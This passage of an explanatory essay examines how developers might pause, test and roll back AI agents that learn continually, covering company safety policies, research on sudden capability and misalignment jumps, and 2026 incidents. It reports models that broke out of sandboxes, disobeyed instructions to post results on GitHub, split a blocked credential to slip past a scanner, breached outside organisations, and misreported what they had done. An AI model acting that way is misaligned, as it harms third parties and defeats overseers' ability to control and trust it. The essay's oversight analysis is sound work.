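Byrnes answered with a test case based on AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Suppose developers stop its training at grandmaster level, an Elo rating of about 2,500, and train an ordinary network on every stage of its progress so far. Byrnes is confident that this network, with its weights frozen, couldn't continue the improvement to 3,500. Wyeth agreed at first, but later said that a future imitation learner could do it if it had the same chess simulator and played about as many games as AlphaZero.

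By then Byrnes and Wyeth disagreed partly about what counts as imitation. In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026), Byrnes argues that if a language model did keep learning, the learning would come from the program that repeatedly gathers data and updates the model's weights. He accepts one version of Wyeth's idea in principle. If developers had already written a family of learning algorithms that included the human one, imitation could help to find it, but they would already have solved continual learning by that point.

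Cohen, Hutter and Nanda allow the person's behaviour to depend on everything that has happened so far, so their imitator could in theory copy someone who learns, but only if its set of models includes one of how that person learns. The dispute is about this assumption, which the theorems also need. Byrnes thinks that for practical networks such a model is far outside the set, and neither side has an experiment that settles the matter.

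His objection already applies to agents that learn by reward, such as Composer with its invalid tool calls. A developer could keep such an agent closer to imitation by having it ask a person whenever it was unsure. But in a field that no person has mastered, the person would have to learn the answer before giving it, so the agent could advance no faster than the person.

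## Stopping learning until each change has been inspected

An agent that asks before each unfamiliar action needs a person on call for as long as it learns. A developer can instead have people approve the learning in batches. The cycle has five steps:

1. The developer saves a checkpoint of everything that learning can change, memories as well as weights.
2. The agent learns until it has used up a set allowance, such as 50 updates or one day.
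3. The developer freezes it by switching off both weight updates and writing to memory.
4. Testers run the same tests on the frozen copy as on the last approved version, and measure its drift from the initial distribution.
5. A reviewer approves the new version, sends it back for corrective training and fresh tests, or discards it and restores the checkpoint.

Cursor runs a short version of this cycle on Composer about every five hours, and its staff test for significant regressions. A coding assistant that had become better at breaking into computers, and no worse at anything else, would pass such a test.

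If the version that is still learning serves users, they are exposed to untested behaviour until the next stop. The developer can avoid this by keeping the last approved version in service and training a copy on its records. Inspections then don't interrupt service, but the copy learns from outdated data, which may also have harmed Pu and colleagues' split-batch run. A developer who wanted only fresh data would have to stop after every update.

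### What to count between stops

The allowance needs a unit, and a jump can slip through whichever unit the developer picks.

| Unit | Example of an allowance | How a jump could get through |
|---|---|---|
| Updates | 50 weight updates | The agent learns by writing notes, so the counter stays at zero |
| Computing power | A doubling of the total used so far | A model that took 100 units to train spends 0.1 units a day on learning in use, so the first stop comes after 1,000 days |
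| Days | One week | Usage rises tenfold, and the agent gets ten weeks' worth of experience before the stop |
| Drift | 0.1 nats, averaged over ordinary traffic | The agent takes up 36 new habits, each in a different thousandth of situations and each rising from a probability of one in a thousand to one half |
| Measured capability | A 5-point rise on a test of writing exploits | The agent learns to trick staff into revealing passwords, which the test doesn't cover |

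Measured capability is closest to what overseers care about, but developers can only learn it by running a test, so they need another measure to decide when to test. They should probably track several measures and stop the agent's learning when any one of them reaches its limit.

### Fixed testing intervals in company policies

AI companies have written such intervals into their safety policies, mainly for models still in training. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 required tests for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold rise in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) and every three months. OpenAI's first framework, according to the forum post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, called for tests at least every time effective compute doubled.

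*A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* argues that the shorter, twofold interval may be wiser. In-context learning emerged fully over a fivefold rise in compute, so another change in risk might need only a threefold rise or less. If an ability grew by the same amount with each doubling of compute and emerged fully over a fivefold rise, checks at every fourfold rise could miss 86% of its growth, while checks at every twofold rise could miss 43%.

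The second version of Anthropic's policy, in October 2024, kept the fourfold rule but lengthened the three-month interval to six months. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, rebuilt the policy around documents called Risk Reports and Frontier Safety Roadmaps. It also dropped the pledge to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Dropping the pledge weakens any testing schedule as a safeguard, because an inspection gives people no extra time if training continues after a bad result.

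OpenAI's later rules depend more on measured capability. Under the April 2025 version of the *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "High" level in a dangerous field needs safeguards before release. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that High capability could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, while Critical capability could create unprecedented ones.

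Legal compliance still uses calendar intervals. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI has committed, under EU rules, to reconsider the safety reports on its most capable models at least every six months, and to revise them if further training changes a model's capabilities. The second condition matters more for an online learner, because an agent that updates every five hours would go through about 880 updates in six months.

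Companies can also shorten the inspection. In April 2025, City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* cited a Financial Times report that OpenAI was giving testers days to examine new models, compared with six months for GPT-4.

### Taking an update back

A reviewer can reject an update only if the developer can undo it. Restoring a checkpoint removes everything the agent has learned since, so the later a problem is found, the more useful learning is lost. If testers don't know when the problem began, they can test the middle checkpoint, then the middle of whichever half contains the first failure, and so on. If the problem persists once it begins, seven tests will find the first bad checkpoint among 128.

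Storage limits how many versions a developer can keep. A model with a trillion weights takes 2 terabytes at two bytes per weight, so a checkpoint every five hours would add nearly 10 terabytes a day. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* warns that the cost could become prohibitive for safeguards that redo an agent's earlier actions, especially if the agent also has a large memory.

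A developer can also withhold each update until a monitor has approved the behaviour behind it. The same essay suggests this for a safeguard in which a monitor rejects suspicious outputs and the agent tries again. The agent would learn only from accepted outputs, and according to the essay there is no strong reason to expect a large loss of capability. However, approving examples one at a time is not enough. The sessions that taught CodeBot to exploit software were legitimate work, and a monitor could reasonably have accepted every one of them, so someone still has to test their combined effect.

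People can edit or delete lessons that the agent stores as text, and a filter can check what the agent kept instead of everything it saw. But the agent may have copied a lesson into other notes or shared it with other agents. If a developer trains the weights on those notes, deleting the text is no longer enough to remove the lesson.

None of these methods reverses what the agent has already done. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model, built to work alone for very long periods, that was trying to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but the public benchmark's instructions were to submit them on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it,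 and then posted the results on GitHub.

OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cite it, including one from Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model that another company was evaluating. The leaked information was a harmless training trick, but closing the page would not have recalled a working exploit or someone's private data either.

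The developer also needs to be careful with the records left by a rejected version, because an earlier checkpoint that is restored and then trained on them may acquire the same habit.

### The stops of 2026

Companies halted training or withdrew models several times in 2026 because of incidents or worrying test results, not because a model had reached a preset limit on learning. We can therefore learn more from these cases about how companies investigate problems than about whether a planned rate of learning would have exposed those problems sooner.

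The GitHub post was one of several failures that led OpenAI to pause internal access to the long-horizon model. In another, a scanner detected an access credential and blocked the model. The model then split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when the program ran. OpenAI doesn't say how long the pause lasted, but by 20 July limited access had been back for several weeks.

Before restoring access, OpenAI turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to retain instructions through long sessions. It also built a monitor that tracks a whole session and can pause it. Staff then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be of low severity. One missed action was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill, but the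 command timed out before it ran. OpenAI acknowledges that a replay may not reproduce the original misbehaviour. The replays also came from known failures, so they are weaker evidence that the safeguards would catch new kinds.

In July, agents in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters, then decided case by case which work could resume. OpenAI also had early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity.

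OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. Staff used the time to strengthen their own research environments, test them with attacks, and extend monitoring. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold while it used smaller runs to test the safeguards and the models' behaviour. It wanted more evidence of alignment before letting the largest run proceed, but gave no numerical threshold. It restarted that run on 28 August.

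Under the new monitoring, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when staff replayed records of the July incident, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face's systems.

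On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations. It reported on 31 August, in the post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

On 20 September a model in training at OpenAI used a configuration error to reach an outside chatbot. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But the run didn't stop automatically as expected, and NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports confusion over whether it should have. Staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. Updates took 28 minutes each in Pu and colleagues' training runs, and at that rate a model could make five more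 in two and a half hours.

OpenAI then paused training and tool use for its most capable models, and resumed on 1 October. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that the pause lasted 11 days. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them reach the live internet, and OpenAI fixed these before restarting. OpenAI found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

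Outside confirmation is limited. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two evaluation groups, METR and Redwood Research, had found further weaknesses during a separate pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents prevent hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the groups it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

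In November OpenAI announced Control Room, a central service that must authorise a research job before a model can produce output for it. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that the service blocks further output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, and that all requests fail if the service goes down. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has not published independent test results or figures on how often it has used the system. The 35 seconds begin only after someone or something has decided to intervene, and making that decision was part of the problem in September.

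In late September OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the Wall Street Journal's report that in internal tests the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI hopes to give the same base model further reinforcement learning. This is the year's closest case to the stop-and-inspect cycle, because testers compared a new version with the previous one, rejected it and went back to an earlier stage. The September pause, by contrast, mainly tested whether OpenAI could contain its models, whatever they had learned.

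### Safety cases for training

A developer could also be required to justify a period of learning before it begins. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. According to Feakins and colleagues, the British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and counted training and fine-tuning as development.

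OpenAI published guidelines for such cases on 29 September 2026, nine days after its model reached the outside chatbot. They apply to reinforcement learning, not deployment. *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, describes them as based on alignment training, containment and monitoring. Under the guidelines, developers should remove training tasks that reward cheating and penalise models that exploit their test environments. They should track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and set thresholds that block further progress. They should also use checkpoints from a training run to attack that run's sandbox, store records where no agent can alter them, and have serious alerts pause a run automatically.

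OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power is hard. But by November it required an approved safety case for every research job in which models act as agents. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model must also pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before public release.

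An agent that learns in use does not fit these stages well, because its training and deployment happen together. OpenAI now trains frontier models with no live internet access, since it can't yet rely on alignment to prevent harm. An agent that updates itself while working for users has no such isolation. Developers could restore the separation by keeping an approved version in service and training a copy on records of its work. The safety case would also need to expire at some point, for example when drift or a test score passed a set value. Otherwise, one approval could cover any amount of later learning.

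### Releasing snapshots of an internal learner

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes one way companies might do this. A company would keep its freely learning agent mostly internal, giving access to a few trusted partners working on hard research problems. It would release frequent snapshots of the agent to the public, each directly replacing the last, but no faster than it could test them thoroughly.

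Snapshots also make the tests more realistic because they include the agent's real memories. After months of work, those memories depend on one another, and testers would struggle to invent a convincing substitute before release. However, according to the essay, regular audits of this kind are likely to take a lot of resources.

This arrangement gives outsiders more time than it gives the company's own staff. Suppose the internal agent gains 0.3 points a day, the company takes a snapshot every 30 days, and testing takes 14 days. Just before each release, the public version is 44 days old and the internal agent is 13.2 points ahead of it, more than the 10-point margin in the earlier example. Staff would be working with an agent well beyond any version the testers had approved. The long-horizon model's failures and the July and September escapes all happened during internal use, evaluation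 or training, so the internal agent's learning would also need to be stopped for inspection.

The essay also suggests a small amount of character training before each daily redeployment, to strengthen the values and manner that developers want in an assistant. Developers can currently apply safety training near the end of a model's development, so little training follows that could undo it. Continual learning removes that advantage, and character training before each release would partly restore it. The essay cautions that methods that are effective for teaching an agent new skills may not work as well for alignment.

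Character training is itself an update, so testers would have to examine the agent after that training. A daily schedule leaves little time for this. If a full audit took a week and the company could run only one at a time, six of every seven versions would reach users with only quicker tests.

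## Whether steady drift brings steady capability gains

Stopping an agent for inspection gives people time to act only if the agent's capabilities grow little between stops. A developer can hold drift to a constant rate, but this keeps the gains small only if capabilities grow in proportion to drift. Simple arithmetic shows that capabilities may grow unevenly even when drift is steady.

### A score can jump while the skill grows steadily

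Suppose an agent has to get ten steps right in a row to finish a task, such as breaking into a computer network, and each step succeeds or fails independently. At 80% reliability per step, it finishes the task in 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, of its attempts. At 95%, it finishes in 60%. A 15-point rise in reliability per step therefore raises the success rate on the whole task by 49 points.

Perfectly steady drift can have the same effect. In the table below, the agent starts at 50% reliability and drifts in equal steps. Each step is about 0.27 long in the measure used earlier for daily allowances, the square root of twice the KL divergence.

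| Steps of drift | Reliability per step of the task | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 64% | 1.1% |
| 2 | 76% | 6.5% |
| 3 | 87% | 23.8% |
| 4 | 94% | 56.7% |
| 5 | 99% | 90.4% |

The first two steps of drift add about 6 points to the whole-task score, and the last two add about 67. If a half-finished break-in does no damage, the danger rises with this score, so overseers face a real jump in danger. They could have anticipated it by testing single steps of the task, which would have shown 76% reliability while the agent was still failing at more than nine in ten of its full attempts.

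The same arithmetic is behind a long dispute about language models. Wei and colleagues (2022) described "emergent abilities" that larger models have and small ones lack, often with a sharp rise in between. Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) replied that many of these jumps came from all-or-nothing scoring, and that smoother measures showed gradual improvement. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) still describes the abilities as sudden, and links them to the point when a model's loss (its prediction error) in early training falls below a threshold. The original dispute was mainly about separate models of different sizes, so it doesn't settle what happens inside one agent as it learns.

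### Plateaus that end suddenly

Sudden gains also happen while a single network is training. Power and colleagues (2022) found that a small network could learn its training examples almost perfectly, do no better than chance on new examples for a long time, and then suddenly get the new ones right. This is called grokking. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), it happens even though the loss curves are smooth. Drift measured on the training examples would give little warning either, because the network already answered those correctly.

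*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports a similar pattern in language models that learn to write programs by reinforcement learning. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, showed almost no progress for a long time, and then the share of training problems it solved completely rose abruptly. The same thing happened when the model learned to simulate bouncing balls, and again with a larger model from another family. This score gives no credit for partial solutions, so the underlying skill may have grown more smoothly than the score did. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) gives a mathematical account of both the plateau and its sudden end.

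A simple case shows how a plateau can arise. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for a certain act and 0 for anything else, and has a single weight, the log-odds of the act. If p is the probability of the act and the learning rate is 1, each update raises the log-odds by p(1 − p) on average. Progress is very slow while p is small, because the agent rarely tries the act and so rarely gets the reward. It takes about 900 updates for p to rise from 0.1% to 1%, another 95 to reach 10%, and only 13 more to reach 50%.

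The drift rate is also uneven in this example. If the developer held it constant instead, the rise would look quite different:

| Rise in the act's probability | Share of the time at a constant learning rate | Share of the time at a constant drift rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 1% | 89% | 9% |
| 1% to 10% | 9% | 29% |
| 10% to 50% | 1% | 62% |

A limit on the drift rate would therefore spread this jump over time. The developer would have to measure drift in the situation where the act is possible, since an average over ordinary traffic can hide a single new habit.

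### Abrupt switches during pre-training

An ability can also vanish suddenly and then come back. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (May 2026), Wen, Wu and colleagues reported abrupt losses and gains across checkpoints from the pre-training of OLMo3 and Apertus, two families of open models with between 7 and 70 billion weights. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text.

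One of their tests shows the model a few sums whose correct answers run 1, 2, 3, and then asks for 68 − 60. The correct answer is 8, but a model that continues the pattern answers 4. The 32-billion-weight OLMo3 scored 81% on this test after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Anyone who tested only the first and last of these checkpoints would have missed the drop to 0%.

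Wen and colleagues found similar switches in several other tests. Some checkpoints picked up what sounded true instead of what was true, or gave the tempting wrong answer to a trick question. The researchers considered several ordinary explanations:

- **All-or-nothing scoring.** They also compared the probabilities that the model gave to right and wrong answers, and the switches were still there.
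- **General instability.** Accuracy followed smooth curves on ten ordinary datasets, including maths word problems.
- **A single bad update.** They gave checkpoints one extra update on a randomly chosen document, and the test results barely changed, even at a high learning rate of 0.01.
- **Noise between neighbouring checkpoints.** Averaging the weights of five successive checkpoints reduced the switching but did not stop it.

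The third result matters most for a limit on each update. The checkpoints around the collapse were 20 billion tokens apart, so the change probably built up over many small updates, none of which would have looked alarming. Drift must have been large on the test's own prompts, because the model's answers changed, but it may have been hard to see on ordinary text.

Wen and colleagues think that general methods and shallow shortcuts compete for limited capacity in the network, and that recent training data determine which one wins. In a small trial, they continued training one checkpoint on data chosen to favour either the shortcut or the general method. The model settled on whichever one the data favoured, but kept switching between the two when trained on random data. The choice of data may therefore matter as much as the speed of learning.

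These results are limited evidence about an agent in use. Pre-training involves far more data than most agents would encounter after release, and the model seems to have switched between methods it already had rather than acquired a new one. Still, a dormant method that suddenly comes back into use could be as dangerous as a new skill.

### Sudden misalignment after narrow training

Training can also change an agent's propensities abruptly. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o to write code with hidden security flaws, and it began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this spread from a narrow task to broadly bad behaviour "emergent misalignment". Turner and colleagues (2025) reported a sharp transition during a simplified version of this training with very few trainable weights.

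*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) repeated the insecure-code training on GPT-4o and 12 open models with up to 671 billion weights. Each model completed 240 neutral sentence openings, such as one about what it would do if someone betrayed its trust, and another model rated the completions from 0 to 10. Because any fine-tuning can make a model behave somewhat worse, Schreiber and Goldstein compared each model's ratings with those of a copy trained on secure code.

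Only two of the 12 open models became misaligned in both of their training runs. In one run of the largest, DeepSeek-V3.1, the gap between the twins stayed near zero for the first eight of 40 training steps, then widened sharply to about 3 points by the end. By step 8 the model had learned 93% of the coding task. In the seven runs that ended in misalignment, models had learned an average of 93% of the task by the last safe checkpoint. An overseer who tested only coding skill would have seen learning level off just as the wider behaviour began to change.

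However, Schreiber and Goldstein counted a checkpoint as safe if the gap was not statistically significant, so they could have missed a small early rise. The warning period also depends on the subject. When they trained models on reckless medical advice, misalignment appeared much earlier, after 38.6% of the task on average.

The change was less abrupt in another set of experiments. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, trained models on several kinds of bad advice and plotted how harmless their answers were against their training loss. In most cases, misalignment grew steadily, with some fluctuations, as the logarithm of the loss fell. In some cases the loss fell very quickly and then levelled off, so a change that was steady relative to loss could still be sudden in time.

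Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, question how robust the reported transition is. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again, and compared its behaviour with movements in the trained weights. The direction of the weights changed suddenly at about step 200 of the first phase, but they saw no such change in the later phases. Movements in the weights did not consistently match the misbehaviour.

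Rao and colleagues' first behavioural results also depended on the safe answers in the data, which happened to be much longer than the risky ones. Forty examples of safe advice seemed to correct the model's misalignment, and further risky advice had little effect. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the model could become misaligned again.

Part of the abruptness may come from the scoring. Rao and colleagues, following Turner's team, counted an answer as misaligned only if a judge model rated its alignment below 30 out of 100 and its coherence above 50. Suppose alignment ratings follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 15. If the average falls steadily from 75 to 60, 45 and 30, the share of answers below 30 rises from 0.1% to 2%, 16% and 50%. Rao and colleagues point out that alignment has no smooth, well-calibrated measure that would settle whether the underlying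 change is abrupt.

There may be early signs to watch for. In OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), models began writing vulnerable code slightly before they misbehaved more broadly. Misalignment also took substantially more training steps to appear under reinforcement learning than under supervised fine-tuning, though a step may not produce the same amount of drift under both.

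Total drift is probably a poor early sign, because an overseer watching it would mostly see a change in writing style. Schreiber and Goldstein cite Arnold and Lörch (2025), who found that changes in alignment made up only about 3% of the total shift in a model's behaviour and came after changes in style and persona had peaked.

### What KL predicts about forgetting

The clearest measured link between drift and capability is about losing skills. In *RL's Razor* (ICLR 2026), Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of versions of a 3-billion-parameter language model on maths, science questions or the use of software tools, and trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. They trained some versions with reinforcement learning, without a KL penalty, and others with supervised fine-tuning. At the same accuracy on the new task, the reinforcement learning versions kept more of their earlier skills.

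The R² of 0.96 quoted earlier is from a toy network that learned to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. It measures how well KL divergence on the new task predicted forgetting. For the language models, R² was 0.71. In the toy network, KL divergence in the opposite direction, KL(π ‖ π₀), predicted forgetting almost as well, with an R² of 0.93, while measures of how far the weights had moved had R² values between 0.34 and 0.58.

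The digit task also shows why reinforcement learning caused less drift. The network is right if it labels a picture of an even digit with any even digit. Suppose it starts out answering 4 with a probability of 40%, 8 with 10%, and odd digits the rest of the time. Reinforcement learning samples the network's own answers and strengthens the correct ones. In the ideal case these keep their relative proportions, so the network ends at 80% for 4 and 20% for 8, with a drift of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Training on supervised examples that always give the answer 8 would also make the network always right, but it would end at 100% for 8, with a drift of ln 10, or 2.30 nats.

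Shenfeld and colleagues prove a general version of this for rewards of 0 or 1. Under idealised conditions, reinforcement learning converges to the fully successful policy with the smallest KL divergence from the starting policy. They also compared four training methods on the science questions. The two that trained on the model's own outputs changed the model less than the two that used outside examples, whether or not the method also trained on wrong answers.

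Researchers tested whether forgetting depended on the training method or on how far training moved a toy network from its original behaviour. They trained it on supervised examples chosen to keep that distance, measured by KL divergence, as small as possible. The network forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning, so a developer could reduce forgetting by choosing training examples close to what the model already does.

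Other studies have found exceptions. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested the prediction on two language models. On one dataset, forgetting increased with KL divergence, but on a biomedical dataset it often decreased. Each comparison used only six trained models, so the evidence is weak either way. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that limiting KL divergence on the current task protects old skills only when the new data are similar enough to the old. Its mathematical bound on forgetting instead uses KL divergence measured on the earlier task.

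None of this shows that drift predicts the gain of new capabilities, and *RL's Razor* suggests that it doesn't. In its comparison, reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning reached the same accuracy on the new task, but reinforcement learning stayed closer to the original model. That tendency protects old skills and also makes drift a less sensitive measure of new ones. A drift limit based on experience with supervised fine-tuning might therefore let an agent trained by reinforcement learning gain much more capability before it reached the limit.

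### A few tokens carry much of the gain

A study from Alibaba's Qwen team shows that a small amount of drift can bring a large gain. In *Sparse but Critical*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen2.5-32B before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. They used two existing training recipes, SimpleRL and DAPO. DAPO limits changes less tightly, with looser clipping and no KL penalty.

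They gave each trained model problems from AIME, a difficult maths competition, and compared its probabilities for every token with the base model's. They measured the difference using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL divergence that never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The divergence was close to zero for more than 98% of tokens under SimpleRL and more than 83% under DAPO. Supervised fine-tuning changed the probabilities for many more tokens.

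An experiment tested whether the few changed tokens mattered. One of the two models wrote each answer, and the other chose the token only where they disagreed strongly. The table gives results for the 2024 competition. Swaps that left the token the same aren't counted.

| Recipe | Model writing most of the answer | Source of the swapped tokens | Average swaps per answer | Accuracy without swaps | Accuracy with swaps |
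|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL | Base | Trained | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | Over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Trained | Base | 29 (5%) | 25.5% | Under 8.3% |
| DAPO | Base | Trained | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | Over 44% |
| DAPO | Trained | Base | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | Under 8.5% |

Swapping in 38 tokens from the trained SimpleRL model roughly tripled the base model's score, bringing it level with the trained model. The trained model lost its whole gain when 29 tokens from the base model were swapped in. Many of the swapped tokens looked interchangeable to a human reader, but they changed the direction of the reasoning. Drift averaged over all tokens would mostly reflect the ones that hardly changed.

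Two other results are more encouraging for oversight. When Meng and colleagues limited the number of swaps per answer, accuracy changed gradually as they raised the limit. At the tokens where the models differed most, the trained model's first choice was usually among the base model's top three. Under DAPO, the base model had given that choice a probability below 1% at only about 5% of these tokens. So most of the new choices were already plausible before training, which fits the premise that a capability first appears in a weak form. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that the rare exceptions may still be important.

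The gradual change doesn't show that accuracy rose gradually during training, because the swaps mix two finished models and need not follow the order in which training made the changes. Meng and colleagues also followed a smaller model through its training, but this analysis measured divergence from the base model, not accuracy. Divergence grew throughout, fastest at the tokens that changed most. The set of changed tokens came to resemble the final set gradually at first, then much faster near the end.

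### Whether a slower rate makes jumps smaller

Researchers have measured several relations that bear on the question, but few of them involve drift itself:

| What changed | What they measured against it | Systems | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from the original model | Loss of old skills | Toy network and small language models | Strong in the toy network, weaker and sometimes reversed in language models |
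| Number of swapped tokens | Accuracy in maths | Qwen2.5-32B, before and after training | Gradual |
| Training loss | Misalignment | Models fine-tuned on bad advice | Mostly smooth |
| Training steps | Misalignment | GPT-4o and open models fine-tuned on insecure code | Absent in most open models, late and sometimes sharp in others |
| Training tokens | Choice of method for solving problems | OLMo3 and Apertus in pre-training | Abrupt, in both directions |

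Only the first two rows concern drift in behaviour. The first is about skills that models lose, and the second compares finished models instead of following one as it learns.

Two experiments came close to testing the effect of the rate of drift. In one, Schreiber and Goldstein trained GPT-4o on insecure code at 3% of the usual learning rate. The gap in alignment between this model and one trained on secure code fell from 2.38 points to 0.56, while the model kept 97.7% of its performance on the coding task. But a model that takes smaller steps through the same data may also end up closer to where it started, so the benefit could have come from less total drift. They also measured only the finished model, so we can't tell how large the jumps were during training.

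Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues varied the learning rate within training runs of about 300 steps. Some schedules lowered it smoothly, and others raised and lowered it repeatedly. They looked for a run that had learned the bad financial advice in its training data at least as well as another run but was better aligned. On their larger sets of questions, the biggest alignment advantage was only 2 to 5 points out of 100. How much the model had learned mattered far more than the schedule. This suggests that slower drift may not change an agent's final behaviour, although the schedules controlled the learning rate and not the drift rate.

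None of these experiments held the total drift fixed, varied its rate, and checked whether slower drift led to smaller gains between inspections. If a slower agent passed through the same series of policies, more inspections would fall within each jump in capability, and testers would see a smaller gain at each one. But a slower agent might learn from different data or settle on different methods, which could make its jumps larger or smaller than a faster agent's.

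## Whether people can notice a change in time and undo it

Inspecting an agent more often helps only if the tests reveal what has changed and someone can reverse it. A test before release can't reveal what an agent learns afterwards. In his blog post for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Barez describes how a government safety institute receives a model from the developer, examines it, and reports on its abilities and risks. The report stays valid as long as users get the version that the institute examined, but a model that learns in use soon becomes a different one.

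Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that release tests also rely on a model treating all users alike. Once each user's copy learns separately, someone would have to test every copy after every change. In *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Chan imagines that every company in the Fortune 500 has its own model and updates it every minute. That would create 720,000 new versions to test each day.

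Monitors become outdated too. A monitor tuned to the released version may raise false alarms over requests that the agent has since learned to handle, and miss new kinds of failure. Chan suggests two methods that might keep working. One is to use small classifiers to monitor a network's internal activity, which takes a fraction of the computation needed to monitor its outputs with a language model. The other is metamorphic testing, which checks a relation between answers that should hold even when the right answers change. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws in the same way by day and by night, even after the laws change. Chan doesn't know of anyone using either method on continual learners and doubts that they would be enough.

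### Mapping where an agent could go

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose testing an agent's trajectory, the path that its capabilities and propensities follow as it gains experience. They want to know before release which kinds of behaviour an agent could develop and how likely each is, and then to forecast each copy's trajectory after release.

To make the map, testers would run many copies of the agent in a sandbox over many sessions. They could write the agent's experiences themselves, simulate users who react to it, or let it choose what to do next. At regular intervals, they would switch off learning and run the same tests.

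These runs would also provide data for a predictive monitor. Each record would contain the agent's state at some point, the experiences that followed, and the behaviour testers then measured. A monitor trained on these records might estimate the chance that an agent's skill at writing exploits will pass a set level within a month. It should also warn when the agent is becoming hard to predict.

A good forecast gives people more time to respond. In the earlier example, an agent gaining 0.6 points a day gained 12.6 points during the week between inspections and the two-week response, exceeding the 10-point margin. If a monitor raised the alert a week earlier, the agent would gain only 8.4 points beyond the alert level before people finished responding, which is within the margin.

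*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) provides something close to such a sandbox for agents that edit their own instructions, memory or tools while their weights stay fixed. The agent is a personal assistant to a fictional user, whose emails, finances, health records and other data fill 89 files. In each of 48 sequences, the agent does five ordinary tasks with learning switched on, then takes five safety tests with learning switched off. A copy of the agent that never learns takes the same tests.

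Learning raised the completion rate on the test tasks from 35.7% to 47.2%. But the agents that learned failed 43.9% of the 720 safety tests, while otherwise identical agents that did not learn failed none. One agent wrote a tool that removed private details only on request.

The twins' record is perfect largely because Das and colleagues searched for tasks that the twin handled safely and the learner did not. A fairer comparison includes every version of a task they tried during the search. The learners failed 32% of these 3,435 attempts and the twins 24%. Even these figures come from a search for failures, so they don't show how often such agents would fail in ordinary use.

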